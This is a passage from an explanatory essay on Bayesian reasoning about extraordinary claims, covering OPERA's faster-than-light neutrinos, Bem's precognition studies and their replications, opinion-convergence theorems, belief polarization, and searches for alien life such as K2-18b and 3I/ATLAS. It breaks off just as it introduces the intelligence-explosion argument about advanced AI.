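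One check used muons, particles produced by cosmic rays, instead of neutrinos from CERN. Muons sometimes travel horizontally through a thin part of the mountain and cross both OPERA and another detector, LVD, about 160 metres away. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, found 306 such muons in past records. These showed that OPERA's clock had been out by about 73 nanoseconds compared with LVD's throughout the period when the data behind the original claim were collected. The error lasted from August 2008 to December 2011 and was absent before and after.

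In June 2012, CERN announced that OPERA, ICARUS, LVD and Borexino had all measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light. *Time delays and advances in classical and quantum systems* (2013) gives OPERA's final figure as 1.6 nanoseconds early, well within the margin of error. CERN's research director, Sergio Bertolucci, said the result was "what we all expected deep down". In the Science News article *Loose cable blamed for speedy neutrinos*, one Nobel laureate said it had always been clear to him that the original claim could not be true. Taken literally, that would be a prior of zero, which would have given CERN no reason to change its beam, as it did, to check the claim.

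### Anomalies after OPERA

Physicists have remained cautious about results that pass the threshold. In 2022, the CDF team in the United States published a mass for the W boson, a particle involved in radioactive decay, that differed from the theoretical prediction by seven sigma. A later measurement by ATLAS disagreed with CDF's. Lyons reviewed the evidence in July 2023 and recommended using the average of all the measurements, though this reduced the discrepancy only slightly. He wanted independent confirmation before anyone drew conclusions about new physics.

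The muon's magnetism raised a different problem. By 2023, its measured strength was about four sigma from the predicted one. The experiment measures essentially one quantity, so there is no look-elsewhere effect. But the prediction comes from a very difficult calculation, and a newer method had brought it closer to the measurement. So the anomaly could come from an error in the prediction, even if the experiment was perfect.

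Another set of anomalies came from LHCb, a CERN experiment that studies the decay of particles called B mesons. Some of these decays seemed to differ from predictions, but in December 2022 the team published a new result that agreed with the predictions much better. The earlier analysis appears to have overlooked a source of background events.

Lyons also recommends *blind analysis*, in which researchers settle their method before they can see the result. In 1979, an experiment seemed to have found isolated quarks, which nobody had seen before. The physicist Luis Alvarez noticed that the raw results needed large corrections and suggested that the team make future corrections blind, after which the team published no more papers on the subject.

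## What happened when psychologists published evidence for precognition?

*Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011), published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, reported nine experiments on precognition, the supposed ability to sense events that have not happened yet. The experiments tested more than a thousand people. Psychologists usually called a result significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, a looser standard than five sigma. Eight of the nine experiments met the 5% standard.

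In the first experiment, 100 students each completed 36 trials in which they saw two curtains on a computer screen and clicked on the one they felt had a picture behind it. The computer chose the picture and its position only after the click. When the picture was erotic, the students picked the right curtain in 828 of 1,560 trials (53.1%), 48 more than expected by chance. With other pictures, they were right 49.8% of the time.

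Other experiments reversed the order of steps in familiar psychological experiments. People are quicker to judge a picture pleasant, for example, if a pleasant word has just flashed on the screen. Bem flashed the word after the judgement and found that people were still about 15 thousandths of a second faster when the word matched the picture. In another pair of experiments, students were better at recalling words they would practise after the test.

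The effects averaged 0.22 standard deviations, which is small but normal for psychology. The nine experiments' combined result was 6.66 sigma from chance, above the five-sigma threshold particle physicists use to claim a discovery.

Bem accepted the maxim. He agreed that the lack of any theory of precognition was a good reason to demand extraordinary evidence, but not a good reason to reject all evidence in advance. He had some cause to worry that psychologists would do that. In a 1979 survey of American professors, 34% of the psychologists said that powers like precognition were impossible, compared with 2% of the other professors.

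### One set of data, several Bayes factors

The journal also published a critique, *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, in which Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) calculated Bayes factors for ten of Bem's tests. They needed a prior on how large the effect would be if precognition existed, and used a default designed for researchers who have no idea what size to expect. One test favoured precognition by almost 6 to 1, three favoured chance by between 3 and 8 to 1, and the other six gave only weak evidence either way.

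Bem, Utts and Johnson replied in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* that the default prior was wildly unrealistic. It gave a 57% probability to effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations and a 6% probability to effects above 10. If precognition were that strong, its existence would not be in dispute. Their own prior gave a 90% probability to effects below 0.5, in line with earlier findings in psychology and parapsychology. When they multiplied the Bayes factors of the nine experiments, the combined Bayes factor was 13,669 to 1 in favour of precognition with their prior and about 1.6 to 1 against it with the default prior.

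The gap of more than 20,000 comes from a modest disagreement compounded over nine experiments. All nine of Bem's results were below 0.5 standard deviations. About 30% of the default prior's probability lies in that range, compared with 90% of the narrower prior's, so each experiment's Bayes factor is roughly three times as large under the narrower prior. Multiplying by three nine times gives about 20,000.

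Bem and colleagues mention that Rouder and Morey, who also criticised the default analysis, objected to multiplying Bayes factors from separate experiments. A wide prior lowers the Bayes factor because it wastes probability on large effects. But once the first experiment has shown that any effect must be small, the Bayes factor for the second shouldn't be lowered again for the same reason. In their illustration, four samples of 100 came from a population with a real effect of 0.2. Multiplying the four default Bayes factors gave 11 to 1 against an effect, while pooling the data gave 54 to 1 in favour.

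Rouder and Morey kept the default prior but assumed the effect was the same size in every experiment, so the penalty applied only once. They also analysed different kinds of material separately, and counted the failures with non-erotic pictures that Bem had left out of his final tally. They excluded three experiments because they couldn't tell which direction the effect should take.

| Assumption about the size of the effect | Bayes factor for precognition |
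|---|---|
| Default prior, nine factors multiplied | 0.63 |
| Same shape of prior, but 90% below 0.5, nine factors multiplied | 1,964 |
| Bell curve, 90% below 0.5, nine factors multiplied | 13,669 |
| Default prior, one common effect: erotic pictures | 1.6 |
| Default prior, one common effect: neutral material | 3.2 |
| Default prior, one common effect: other emotional pictures | about 40 |

Bem and colleagues were right about the default prior, since hardly anyone who took precognition seriously expected effects that large. *Why Bayesian Psychologists Should Change the Way They Use the Bayes Factor* similarly concludes from the exchange that researchers should turn what they already know into a prior or choose a default that gives well-calibrated results. But Bem and colleagues chose their prior after the data were collected, and their total depends on treating all nine experiments as sound.

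### Does precognition exist at all?

A prior on the size of an effect is separate from a prior on whether the effect exists. Wagenmakers and colleagues used one in 10^20 as an illustrative prior probability that precognition exists. They argued that nobody knows of an organ or a mechanism for it, and that natural selection should have spread such a useful ability widely. They also treated casinos' profits as evidence against it. Somebody who started with 100 euros, bet 10 at a time and predicted red or black at roulette 53.1% of the time would have a 48.6% chance of reaching a million before going broke.

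Someone with a prior of one in a million who accepted the factor of 13,669 would give precognition a probability of about 1.4%. With a factor of 40, the odds would still be 25,000 to 1 against. If the prior were one in 10^20, even the larger factor would raise the probability to only about one in seven quadrillion.

Bem and colleagues complained that an extreme sceptic can choose a prior low enough to defeat any reasonable data. But Wagenmakers and colleagues, who had used a prior of one in 10^20, calculated that if about 2,000 people performed as well as those in Bem's first experiment, the Bayes factor would reach about 10^24 and convince even them. This assumes a flawless experiment. If there were even one chance in a million of an undetected error that could produce the same scores, a prior of one in 10^20 would in effect be zero. The complaint is therefore fair against anyone who really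 holds that prior, though Wagenmakers and colleagues said they were not trying to state their own beliefs precisely.

### The replications

Several independent teams soon tried to repeat Bem's experiments and failed. But by 2014 Bem and three co-authors had combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and reported a Bayes factor of more than a billion. In the Center for Open Science's *Bem is Back* (2014), a sceptic recalls that colleagues asked whether such overwhelming statistics had changed the sceptic's opinion, and calls the question legitimate.

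Wagenmakers and colleagues had already argued in 2011 that if some of the experiments share the same faults, combining them also combines the faults. They quoted George Price, a critic of parapsychology, who wrote in 1955 that a thousand experiments with astronomical odds would not impress him and asked for "just one good experiment".

The Transparent Psi Project repeated Bem's first experiment, partly because it had produced the largest effect in the combined analysis. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) describe in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* how a panel of 29 researchers agreed on the design beforehand. Fifteen favoured a paranormal interpretation of Bem's results and fourteen did not, and Bem took part. The software sent each result straight to a public repository, where any later tampering would show, and outside auditors checked the procedure.

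To address the dispute over priors, the agreed design also required the team to calculate three Bayes factors, each with a different prior: one that gave equal probability to all hit rates from 50% to 100%, a version of Bem, Utts and Johnson's prior, and one taken from Bem's original data. The team would decide in favor of a hypothesis only if all three factors exceeded 25 in the same direction and a conventional test gave the same result.

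Ten laboratories tested 2,115 people. In 37,836 trials with erotic pictures, the hit rate was 49.89%, and all four statistical tests favoured chance. The conclusion therefore held under every prior that the two sides had accepted.

The smaller the supposed ability, the less this result counts against it. The result is about 10^34 times as probable if participants were purely guessing as it is if they had an ability that gives Bem's 53.1% hit rate. That ratio falls to about ten thousand for a hit rate of 51%, and to only about two for 50.2%. Kekecs and colleagues therefore say that Bem's finding was probably an artefact, and that their result does not disprove extrasensory perception in general.

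The largest replication, *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues), appeared in November 2025. It used almost the same procedure in three online studies with 26,483 participants.

| Study | Trials with erotic pictures | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bem's first experiment | 1,560 | 53.1% |
| Transparent Psi Project | 37,836 | 49.89% |
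| Walleczek and colleagues, first study | 37,836 | 49.48% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, second study | 127,000 | 49.65% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, third study | 217,800 | 50.07% |

The first study found no precognition, but its hit rate was slightly below chance, so the team registered a plan to test for a deviation in either direction. The second study's hit rate was also low, with a p-value of 0.013. A p-value of that size can favour a real effect by at most about 6.5 to 1, though a believer could say that people were using precognition to avoid the erotic pictures. The third study was large enough to settle the question, and its result is about 8,000 times as probable under chance as under a true hit rate of 49.61%, the average of the first two studies. The team also replaced the human guessers with a random number generator and found no sign of a procedural bias that could explain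 the low scores. They say the source of the second result remains unidentified, but they consider a false positive more plausible than a paranormal effect.

### Evidence against the methods

Many readers had decided long before these replications that Bem's paper was evidence of something wrong with psychology. Wagenmakers and colleagues wrote that his results should change beliefs about methods rather than about precognition.

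Their main complaint was that Bem had mixed exploring the data with testing a hypothesis. His first experiment used erotic, neutral, negative, positive and romantic pictures, and only the erotic ones gave a positive result. If he would have reported success with any of the five, and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, he had about a 23% chance of getting at least one. In one experiment he also analyzed men and women separately, although he acknowledged that earlier research had found no consistent sex difference. Nobody can tell how many other analyses he tried. In a book chapter on writing journal articles, he had advised psychologists to examine their data from every angle and "go on a fishing expedition for something—anything—interesting."

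Was it reasonable to blame the methods, or did that just avoid an unwelcome conclusion? With a false-positive rate of 5%, the chance of at least eight false positives in nine experiments is about one in three billion. If loose methods raised the rate to 50%, the chance would be about one in fifty. Suppose you began with a credence of one in a million in precognition and one in ten that psychologists' methods were that loose. If precognition were real and each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting it, as Bem intended, the chance of at least eight successes would be about 44%.

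On these figures, Bem's results raise the probability of loose methods from 10% to more than 99.9%, and that of precognition from one in a million to about one in 4,500. Blaming the methods is therefore sound updating, much like Jaynes's conclusion that fraud or error explained Mrs Stewart's scores. Claiming that the results gave precognition no support would be unsound. Someone who started with a credence of one in a hundred in precognition should have come to think it about twice as likely as loose methods, at least until the replications.

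Some psychologists who blamed their methods for this result also questioned findings that those methods had produced elsewhere. Continuing to trust the methods everywhere else would have been another refusal to update. Wagenmakers and colleagues said that many accepted findings might rest on the same bad habits. Evidence for this came in 2015, when a large project repeated 31 studies from the journal that had published Bem's paper. Thirty of the 31 original results had been significant, but only 6 of the replications were. *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology* counts Bem's paper among the events that led psychologists to reform their methods.

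Replication Index's *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018) goes further. In a note added in 2023, it treats the failed joint replication as indirect confirmation that Bem used questionable practices. The failure makes it more likely that something went wrong in 2011, but it can't show that the cause was deliberate selection rather than honest exploration or luck.

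### Did the standard of proof move?

Parapsychologists complain that critics raise the standard of proof whenever somebody meets it. Bem's case gives them some support. Wagenmakers and colleagues concede that he "played by the implicit rules" of academic publishing and presented many more studies than usual. Critics then asked for Bayes factors, and when a Bayesian analysis also favoured precognition, they still wanted experiments with every decision fixed in advance. Rabeyron, who is sympathetic to psi research, points out in *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* (2020) that many psychologists could draw the lesson about methods because they already assumed precognition was impossible.

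Raising a standard because somebody has found a flaw in the old one is different from raising it because a result is unwelcome. The 2015 replications suggest that the flaw was real. But researchers asked to meet a new standard are entitled to know what it is before they start. The Transparent Psi Project set out in advance what would count as success for either side. Parapsychologists were early supporters of such rules. In the 1970s, according to Kekecs and colleagues, the *European Journal of Parapsychology* introduced an early form of registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's plan before the results exist.

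Some believers have changed their standard of evidence too. Walleczek and colleagues describe several explanations that parapsychologists offer for failed replications, including that the experimenter's own paranormal powers interfered and that the failure is itself a paranormal effect. If a theory predicts success and failure equally well, neither outcome can support it.

More specific explanations are testable. For example, people who reliably score above chance might cancel out people who reliably score below it. If so, a person's score on odd-numbered trials should predict their score on even-numbered ones, but Kekecs and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.026. *Examining implicit beliefs in a replication attempt of a time-reversed priming task* (Schlitz and Delorme, 2021) examined whether the beliefs of experimenters and participants affect the results. FORRT's *Feeling the future*,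 a record of attempts to replicate Bem's paper, lists this attempt as a failure that supported only one of its hypotheses.

### Should journals publish extraordinary claims?

The same disagreement about standards appears in Shiffrin, Matzke and colleagues' *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?* (2021), a written debate among nine researchers. Their example is a report that honeybees can do arithmetic. Richard Shiffrin found this hard to believe, but Jonathon Crystal, who studies animal cognition, pointed to many earlier experiments in which bees had responded to number. A claim that seems extraordinary to most readers can therefore seem fairly ordinary to specialists.

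Shiffrin applies the maxim to accepting a claim, which usually happens after a long series of tests, and not to publishing it. He would tolerate many false leads to get a few important discoveries, and thinks that most mistaken papers do little harm because people ignore them. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who led the critique of Bem, replies that journals usually want strong claims, that many extraordinary claims will be false, and that a published claim is very hard to dislodge. His example is the discredited study linking vaccines to autism.

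Joachim Vandekerckhove objects to choosing papers by their results, whether surprising or not, because readers then can't tell how many failures went unpublished. He prefers researchers to register their studies publicly before collecting data. Mary Murphy warns against relying on any single test of value, since some worthwhile research, such as work on rare events, is impossible to repeat. Suyog Chandramouli suggests that when journals publish an implausible claim, they also print the reviewers' doubts and their reasons for accepting the paper.

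Shiffrin and Wagenmakers can both cite Bem's paper in support of their views. Publishing it exposed weaknesses that affected far more than parapsychology, but a test whose design both sides had accepted was not published until twelve years later.

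## When does shared evidence bring people with different priors together?

Richard Shiffrin found it hard to believe that honeybees can do arithmetic, but Jonathon Crystal did not. Two people like them can read about the same new experiment, apply Bayes' theorem correctly and still disagree. Suppose one reader starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 on a claim and another with odds of 1 to 4, and both accept that an experiment favours the claim by 100 to 1. The first reader's odds become 1 to 10, a probability of 9%, while the second's become 25 to 1, a probability of 96%.

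On the Bayesian reading, the claim is extraordinary for the first reader, who needs a likelihood ratio above 1,000 to think it more probable than not, but barely surprising for the second, who needs a ratio above 4. So the maxim can't set a single standard of evidence for both readers.

### A ratio that shared evidence cannot change

Write A and B for the two readers' prior odds and L for the likelihood ratio they agree on. Their posterior odds are L × A and L × B, and dividing one by the other gives

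**(L × B) / (L × A) = B / A**

The second reader's odds are still 250 times the first's after the experiment. Since 250 is close to 2^8, the first reader needs about eight more doublings of the odds than the second to reach any given credence.

The readers' probabilities can still come together, because a large difference in odds becomes a small difference in probability near 0 or 1.

| Likelihood ratio both accept | First reader | Second reader | Gap in percentage points |
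|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 20% | 20 |
| 10 | 1% | 71% | 70 |
| 100 | 9% | 96% | 87 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99.6% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 91% | 99.96% | 9 |
| 1 million | 99.9% | 99.9996% | 0.1 |

The gap between the two readers grows at first, is widest at a likelihood ratio of about 63, and then shrinks. Fairly good evidence can therefore make a disagreement look worse, even though both readers have moved in the same direction and neither has made a mistake.

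The ratio between two people's odds stays constant only when the evidence is new to both of them. Crystal already knew of many experiments in which bees had responded to number. If the second reader's higher odds come entirely from results that the first has never seen, describing those results will multiply the first reader's odds by 250 and leave the second's unchanged. Before arguing about priors, it helps to find out what evidence the other person has seen.

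The eclipse of 1919 shows how strong evidence can overwhelm a difference in priors. General relativity predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, and Newton's theory predicted half that if gravity acts on light. Arthur Eddington's group measured 1.61, give or take 0.31, and Andrew Crommelin's measured 1.98, give or take 0.12. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates that the first result favoured Einstein over Newton by 15 to 1 and the second by about 4 × 10^17 to 1. After both results, someone who had started at a million to one against Einstein would be at about six trillion to one in his favour, and would have no practical disagreement with someone who had started at even odds.

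But the second figure assumes that measurement errors follow a bell curve out to nine standard deviations. If there was a one-in-a-thousand chance of a telescope fault that would have produced Crommelin's result under Newton's theory, the likelihood ratio for that result could not exceed 1,000. The doubter's final probability would then be no more than 1.5%, while the other person's could be 99.99%.

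### The convergence theorems

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under certain conditions, people who keep updating on the same data will eventually agree. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) summarizes the result as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data".

Suppose you and a neighbour are forecasting an endless series of observations. You are "not too opinionated" if you give probability zero only to events that your neighbour also gives probability zero. Your neighbour should then be certain that your forecasts will become arbitrarily close to theirs. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* adds the two-way version, in which you both rule out exactly the same events, so both of you should be certain of agreement. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging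 and testing opinions*, show that this condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities of an endless list of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Without that assumption, people whose opinions are compatible at the start can disagree for ever.

The condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because it covers events in the infinite future. Suppose your neighbour is certain that a coin is fair, while you treat every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the coin is fair, your forecast for the next toss will approach your neighbour's 50%. But however many tosses you both see, your neighbour will remain certain that the long-run proportion of heads is exactly one half, and you will still give that a probability of zero. Mathematicians call agreement about the near future *weak merging*,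 and it is enough for most practical purposes. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) studies which streams of data produce it.

Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a related theorem in 1982 about hypotheses stated in a formal language that includes arithmetic. If the data would eventually distinguish any two possible worlds, a Bayesian should be certain that their credence in each hypothesis will approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Two Bayesians who give probability zero to the same statements should expect to end up agreeing. But *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that no formula of arithmetic can define the credences of such a Bayesian. They would have to be certain of every truth of arithmetic from the start, so no computer could calculate their credences.

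Both theorems describe what people should expect given their own beliefs. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, on its Bayesian interpretation, concerns only a Bayesian's own beliefs, so a person can be certain of reaching the truth and never reach it. The philosopher Gordon Belot (2013) imagines someone who sees the binary digits of a number one at a time and has to judge whether the number is rational, that is, whether its digits eventually repeat. For any Bayesian, infinitely many sequences would prevent their credence from converging on the right answer. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the Bayesian gave all those sequences together a probability of zero.

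### Disagreements that outlast the evidence

The theorems don't limit how long agreement can take. If one experiment a year favours the claim by 1.1 to 1, the second reader will reach even odds after 15 years and the first after 73. The theorems apply to both readers, but they may die before they agree.

The two readers may also disagree about the likelihood ratio. If the first thinks there is one chance in ten that the laboratory would report success even if the claim were false, that reader can treat the report as favouring the claim by at most 10 to 1. If the second still accepts 100 to 1, the gap between their odds grows from a factor of 250 to at least 2,500. Further reports from the same laboratory could widen it again.

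People with different priors can sometimes settle a dispute over what the evidence shows by testing the assumption that divides them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same evidence can support either of two hypotheses, depending on what is assumed about how an instrument works, but that evidence can also favour one of those assumptions over the other. For example, physicists who disagreed about OPERA's neutrinos could measure the delay in a fibre without first agreeing about relativity.

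Agreement is harder to reach when the distrusted source is an expert who may be bluffing. Pomatto and colleagues show that if experts may announce any coherent opinion, an ignorant expert can find a strategy for passing any test that honest experts would expect to pass. But if experts must stick to opinions for which the Blackwell-Dubins conclusion holds, there is a test that can expose ignorant experts.

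### When the same evidence drives people apart

Two people can see the same evidence and both become surer of opposite views. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that whether this is irrational depends on what else they believe, though psychologists have often treated it as a sign of irrationality.

If people with different priors agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, they can't move in opposite directions, because a likelihood ratio above 1 raises everybody's odds. So one person's credence can't rise to 60% while the other's falls to 60% on the same evidence. Anyone who thinks opponents can reasonably move towards each other in this way should therefore accept that they can also reasonably move apart.

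Shared evidence can bring people closer together or move them further apart if a third factor affects it. In an example from Jern and colleagues, a patient has one of two diseases, and a high cholesterol reading is most likely with disease 1 and low blood sugar, or with disease 2 and high blood sugar. Suppose a high reading has a 90% chance in those two cases and a 10% chance otherwise. Dr A gives disease 1 a 60% probability and is 90% sure that the patient's blood sugar is low. Dr B gives disease 1 a 40% probability and is 90% sure that the blood sugar is high. If the cholesterol reading is high, Dr A considers that result 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6, times as probable under disease 1 as under disease 2, so her credence in disease 1 rises to 87%. Dr B considers it about 4.6 times as probable under disease 2, so his credence in disease 1 falls to 13%. They agree completely about how the test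 works, and measuring the patient's blood sugar would do more to bring them together than repeating the cholesterol test.

In the best-known experiment on polarization, from 1979, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Supporters became more confident that it deters crime, and opponents became less confident. The psychologists who ran the experiment blamed biased thinking. Jern and colleagues offer another explanation, in which people suspect that researchers' findings reflect what the researchers already believed, and also think that most researchers disagree with them.

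Suppose a supporter thinks that researchers lean against deterrence. She might expect a study to find deterrence 40% of the time if it exists and 5% of the time if it doesn't. The favourable study then counts 8 to 1 for deterrence, and the unfavourable one only about 1.6 to 1 against, since biased researchers would probably have reported that result even if deterrence existed. Together the two studies multiply her odds by about five. An opponent with the opposite suspicion would divide his odds by about five after reading the same studies.

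This shows only that the participants *could* have been reasoning well. Simulations by Jern, Chang and Kemp, in *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, suggest that such cases are fairly common among the Bayesian models they considered. But *Rational Polarization* points out that a standard Bayesian's current credence must equal the average of the credences they expect to have later. So the supporter can become more confident after seeing one study on each side only if other results, such as two unfavourable studies, would have made her less confident. This defence doesn't cover people who know in advance that whatever they read will strengthen their views.

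### Looking for the one correct prior

Much of this trouble would disappear if everyone could start from a single correct prior. The oldest proposal is the *principle of indifference*, the objective Bayesians' rule of spreading credence evenly across the hypotheses. Another is to favor simple hypotheses, for instance by halving a hypothesis's prior for each extra bit needed to write it down.

Indifference and simplicity can give very different answers. Suppose a machine prints twenty digits, each 0 or 1, and the first nineteen alternate perfectly. If all 2^20 possible sequences were equally likely at the start, the two that remain are still equally likely, so the chance that the pattern continues is 50%. Someone who favours simplicity might give the rule "keep alternating" a prior of one in a thousand and spread the rest evenly over the sequences. The nineteen digits favour the rule by 2^19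 to 1, so this person is now 99.9% sure that the pattern will continue. Here simplicity looks clearly better, because treating all sequences as equally likely is the same as assuming a fair coin, which kept Lindley's scientist from learning.

Yet simplicity depends on the language used to measure it. If "keep alternating" takes twenty more bits to write in one language than in another, its prior is about a million times lower in the first. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff based a general theory of induction on priors of this kind. Some critics object that these priors are subjective. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* describes one reply, that people who use different priors will come to agree as the data accumulate. That reply relies on the convergence theorems, so it helps only where there are enough data.

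A third approach is to count how often similar claims have been true. This works well for Fred's medical test, because doctors know how many people have the condition. Elsewhere it is often unclear which claims are similar. For example, in the dispute about whether ours is the most influential century, Ord's choice between counting from the first humans and counting from the first farmers made a thirtyfold difference.

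It may be more honest to use a range of priors than a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a Covid test that detects 94% of infections in people with symptoms and gives a false positive in 2% of those without the infection. If between 5% and 9% of people with symptoms have Covid, a positive result raises the probability of infection to between 71% and 82%, which is precise enough to act on. But if the priors range from one in a million to one half, the same result leaves probabilities from 0.005% to 98%. A range that includes every probability between 0 and 1 still includes them all after any finite amount of evidence.

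### Life elsewhere, with a sample of one

Astronomers looking for alien life have no base rate. Wright (2021), in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, notes that we have only one example of a planet with life, and that we live on it. Anyone who asks how common life is will be on an inhabited planet, whether life is common or extremely rare, so life on Earth is weak evidence about how common it is elsewhere.

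Treating all possibilities as equally likely doesn't settle which prior to use, because the result depends on how you divide them. If every fraction of habitable planets with life from 0 to 1 is equally likely, you should be 99.9% sure that the fraction is above one in a thousand. If each power of ten from one in 10^15 up to 1 is equally likely, you should be only 20% sure. Counting similar cases doesn't settle the prior either. Every announced sign of alien life so far has failed or remained in dispute, but the only planet known to have had oceans for billions of years has life.

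Some people have been extremely confident despite this gap. According to Kipping and Wright, William Herschel thought in 1780 that the Moon was almost certainly inhabited. In 2010 the lead discoverer of the planet Gliese 581g put the chance of life there at 100%, but later studies found that the planet probably doesn't exist. Carl Sagan was more careful. In 1982 he and 72 other scientists, some of them sceptics, signed a petition saying that no argument about whether alien intelligence exists could replace a search for it.

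Kipping and Wright calculate how a strong prior changes what a search must achieve. If every fraction of inhabited planets is equally likely, as in Kipping's 2026 calculation, nine empty planets are enough to move someone from even odds to 10 to 1 against life. Someone who began at 100 to 1 in favour of life needs 999 to reach the same odds, because even with a perfect instrument, N empty planets favour "no life" by only N + 1 to 1. They call the second person "biased", but not always as a criticism. If one observer reports that a glass fell upwards, a great deal of earlier data justifies a strong prior in favour of gravity. They think such priors are usually out of place at the frontier of knowledge, where there is little earlier data to justify them.

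Positive results can fail to bring people together because the possibility of undiscovered natural processes limits how confident anyone can be in aliens. Suppose astronomers become certain that no known process can explain some observation. An astronomer who thought beforehand that such an anomaly had a 5% chance of being natural will end up at 19 to 1 in favour of aliens, and one who thought the chance was 50% will end up at even odds. Repeating the observation won't bring them any closer.

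Oxygen shows why the second astronomer has a point. Astronomers once favoured it as a sign of life, but researchers have since found several ways for lifeless planets to produce it. Finding oxygen together with methane would be more convincing, since the two gases destroy each other. But the oxygen could come from a lifeless planet and the methane from a moon too close to it for a telescope to separate them. Astronomers could look for such a moon, and both sides would interpret that evidence the same way. Kipping's 2026 proposal to compare two groups of planets has a similar aim.

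### K2-18b

In April 2025 a team led by Nikku Madhusudhan at the University of Cambridge reported possible signs of life on K2-18b, a planet 124 light years away. Using the James Webb Space Telescope, they found what looked like dimethyl sulfide or a related gas, dimethyl disulfide, in the planet's atmosphere. On Earth, living things such as marine plankton produce nearly all of these gases. The team put the result at three sigma, said more observations were needed, and did not claim to have discovered life.

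The university's announcement explained three sigma as a 0.3% probability that the result was due to chance, the same mistake reporters had made with the Higgs boson. A p-value of 0.3% can favour a real signal by at most about 21 to 1. Someone who had thought it 1% likely that the planet's air contained that much of either gas could raise that probability to 18% at most, while someone who had thought it 50% likely could raise it to 95%.

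Critics mostly disputed the likelihoods, not the priors. Jake Taylor at Oxford tested whether the data contained any features and found that a flat line fitted them adequately. Luis Welbanks and colleagues considered more gases and found that many mixtures without either of the original two fitted as well or better. The original likelihood ratio had compared those two gases with too few alternatives. More telescope time can resolve this kind of dispute even among people with different priors about alien life.

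Even if the gas were detected with certainty, the question of life would remain open. Scientists had already found dimethyl sulfide on a comet and produced it in the laboratory from simple gases, without any living thing. Like the patient's blood sugar, the type of planet is a third factor that affects what the evidence means. Madhusudhan's team thinks K2-18b may have an ocean under a hydrogen atmosphere, while others think it has no habitable surface. Someone who believes in the ocean would take the gas as a sign of plankton, while someone who doesn't would take it as a sign of unfamiliar chemistry.

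### Loeb's interstellar objects

The Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb wants scientists to start with fairly even odds between natural and artificial explanations. In 2017 astronomers discovered 'Oumuamua, the first known interstellar object to enter the solar system. As it left, it accelerated slightly in a way that gravity alone didn't explain, but nobody could see the escaping gas that would push a comet. Loeb and Shmuel Bialy suggested that sunlight might be pushing a very thin sheet, possibly an artificial sail. Other astronomers proposed natural explanations, such as hydrogen escaping from ice.

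Wright defends part of Loeb's approach. He accepts the Bayesian reading of the maxim, but distinguishes two claims made by people who challenge it: that everybody's prior for some idea is too low, and that the evidence has made the idea nearly certain. A strange object can be a good reason to reconsider a prior even if it turns out to be a rock.

Wright's own example is the idea that another technological species lived on Earth long before us. He had thought this almost impossible because he assumed such a species would have left obvious traces. Work by Gavin Schmidt and Adam Frank persuaded him that the traces might not be obvious. He still thinks the idea unlikely, but no longer puts it close to zero. His low "prior" had included the mistaken judgement that the lack of traces was strong evidence against the idea. Wright does not extend this tolerance to conclusions. He says the maxim should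 have its "strongest force" when a searcher finds a signal that looks artificial, and he advises searchers to decide before they start how much evidence they would need to announce a detection.

A third interstellar object, 3I/ATLAS, arrived in 2025. Loeb listed its odd features, including a path within five degrees of the plane in which the planets orbit. He put the chance of that at 0.2% for an object arriving from a random direction. This counts in favour of a spacecraft only if a spacecraft would be more likely to take such a path than a natural object would be. Loeb suggested it would, to pass near several planets. If every spacecraft did so, the likelihood ratio would be 500 to 1.

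But he chose the feature after seeing the object. If he might have found any of a hundred independent features equally striking, and each had a 0.2% chance of appearing, an ordinary comet would have an 18% chance of showing at least one. Kipping and Wright also warn that sufficiently advanced aliens could explain any observation. The hypothesis of a craft that might have come from anywhere can explain this path, but it makes the path no more probable than the comet hypothesis does.

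In a paper that July, Loeb and two colleagues had written that the object was by far most likely to be natural, probably a comet. Astronomers then observed it giving off gas and dust, as comets do. In November NASA said it was a comet, but Loeb kept adding to his list of anomalies.

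## Which claim about advanced AI is the extraordinary one?

Both sides of the dispute over advanced AI quote the maxim at each other, whereas astronomers who disagree about alien life know which claim needs the strong evidence. Some people call it extraordinary to predict that machines will far surpass human intelligence, or that they will kill everyone. Others say the extraordinary claim is that anyone can build such machines safely.

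### Growth that keeps speeding up

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses the maxim against the idea of an "intelligence explosion", which the statistician I. J. Good described in the 1960s. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a machine better than itself, which could design a better one still.

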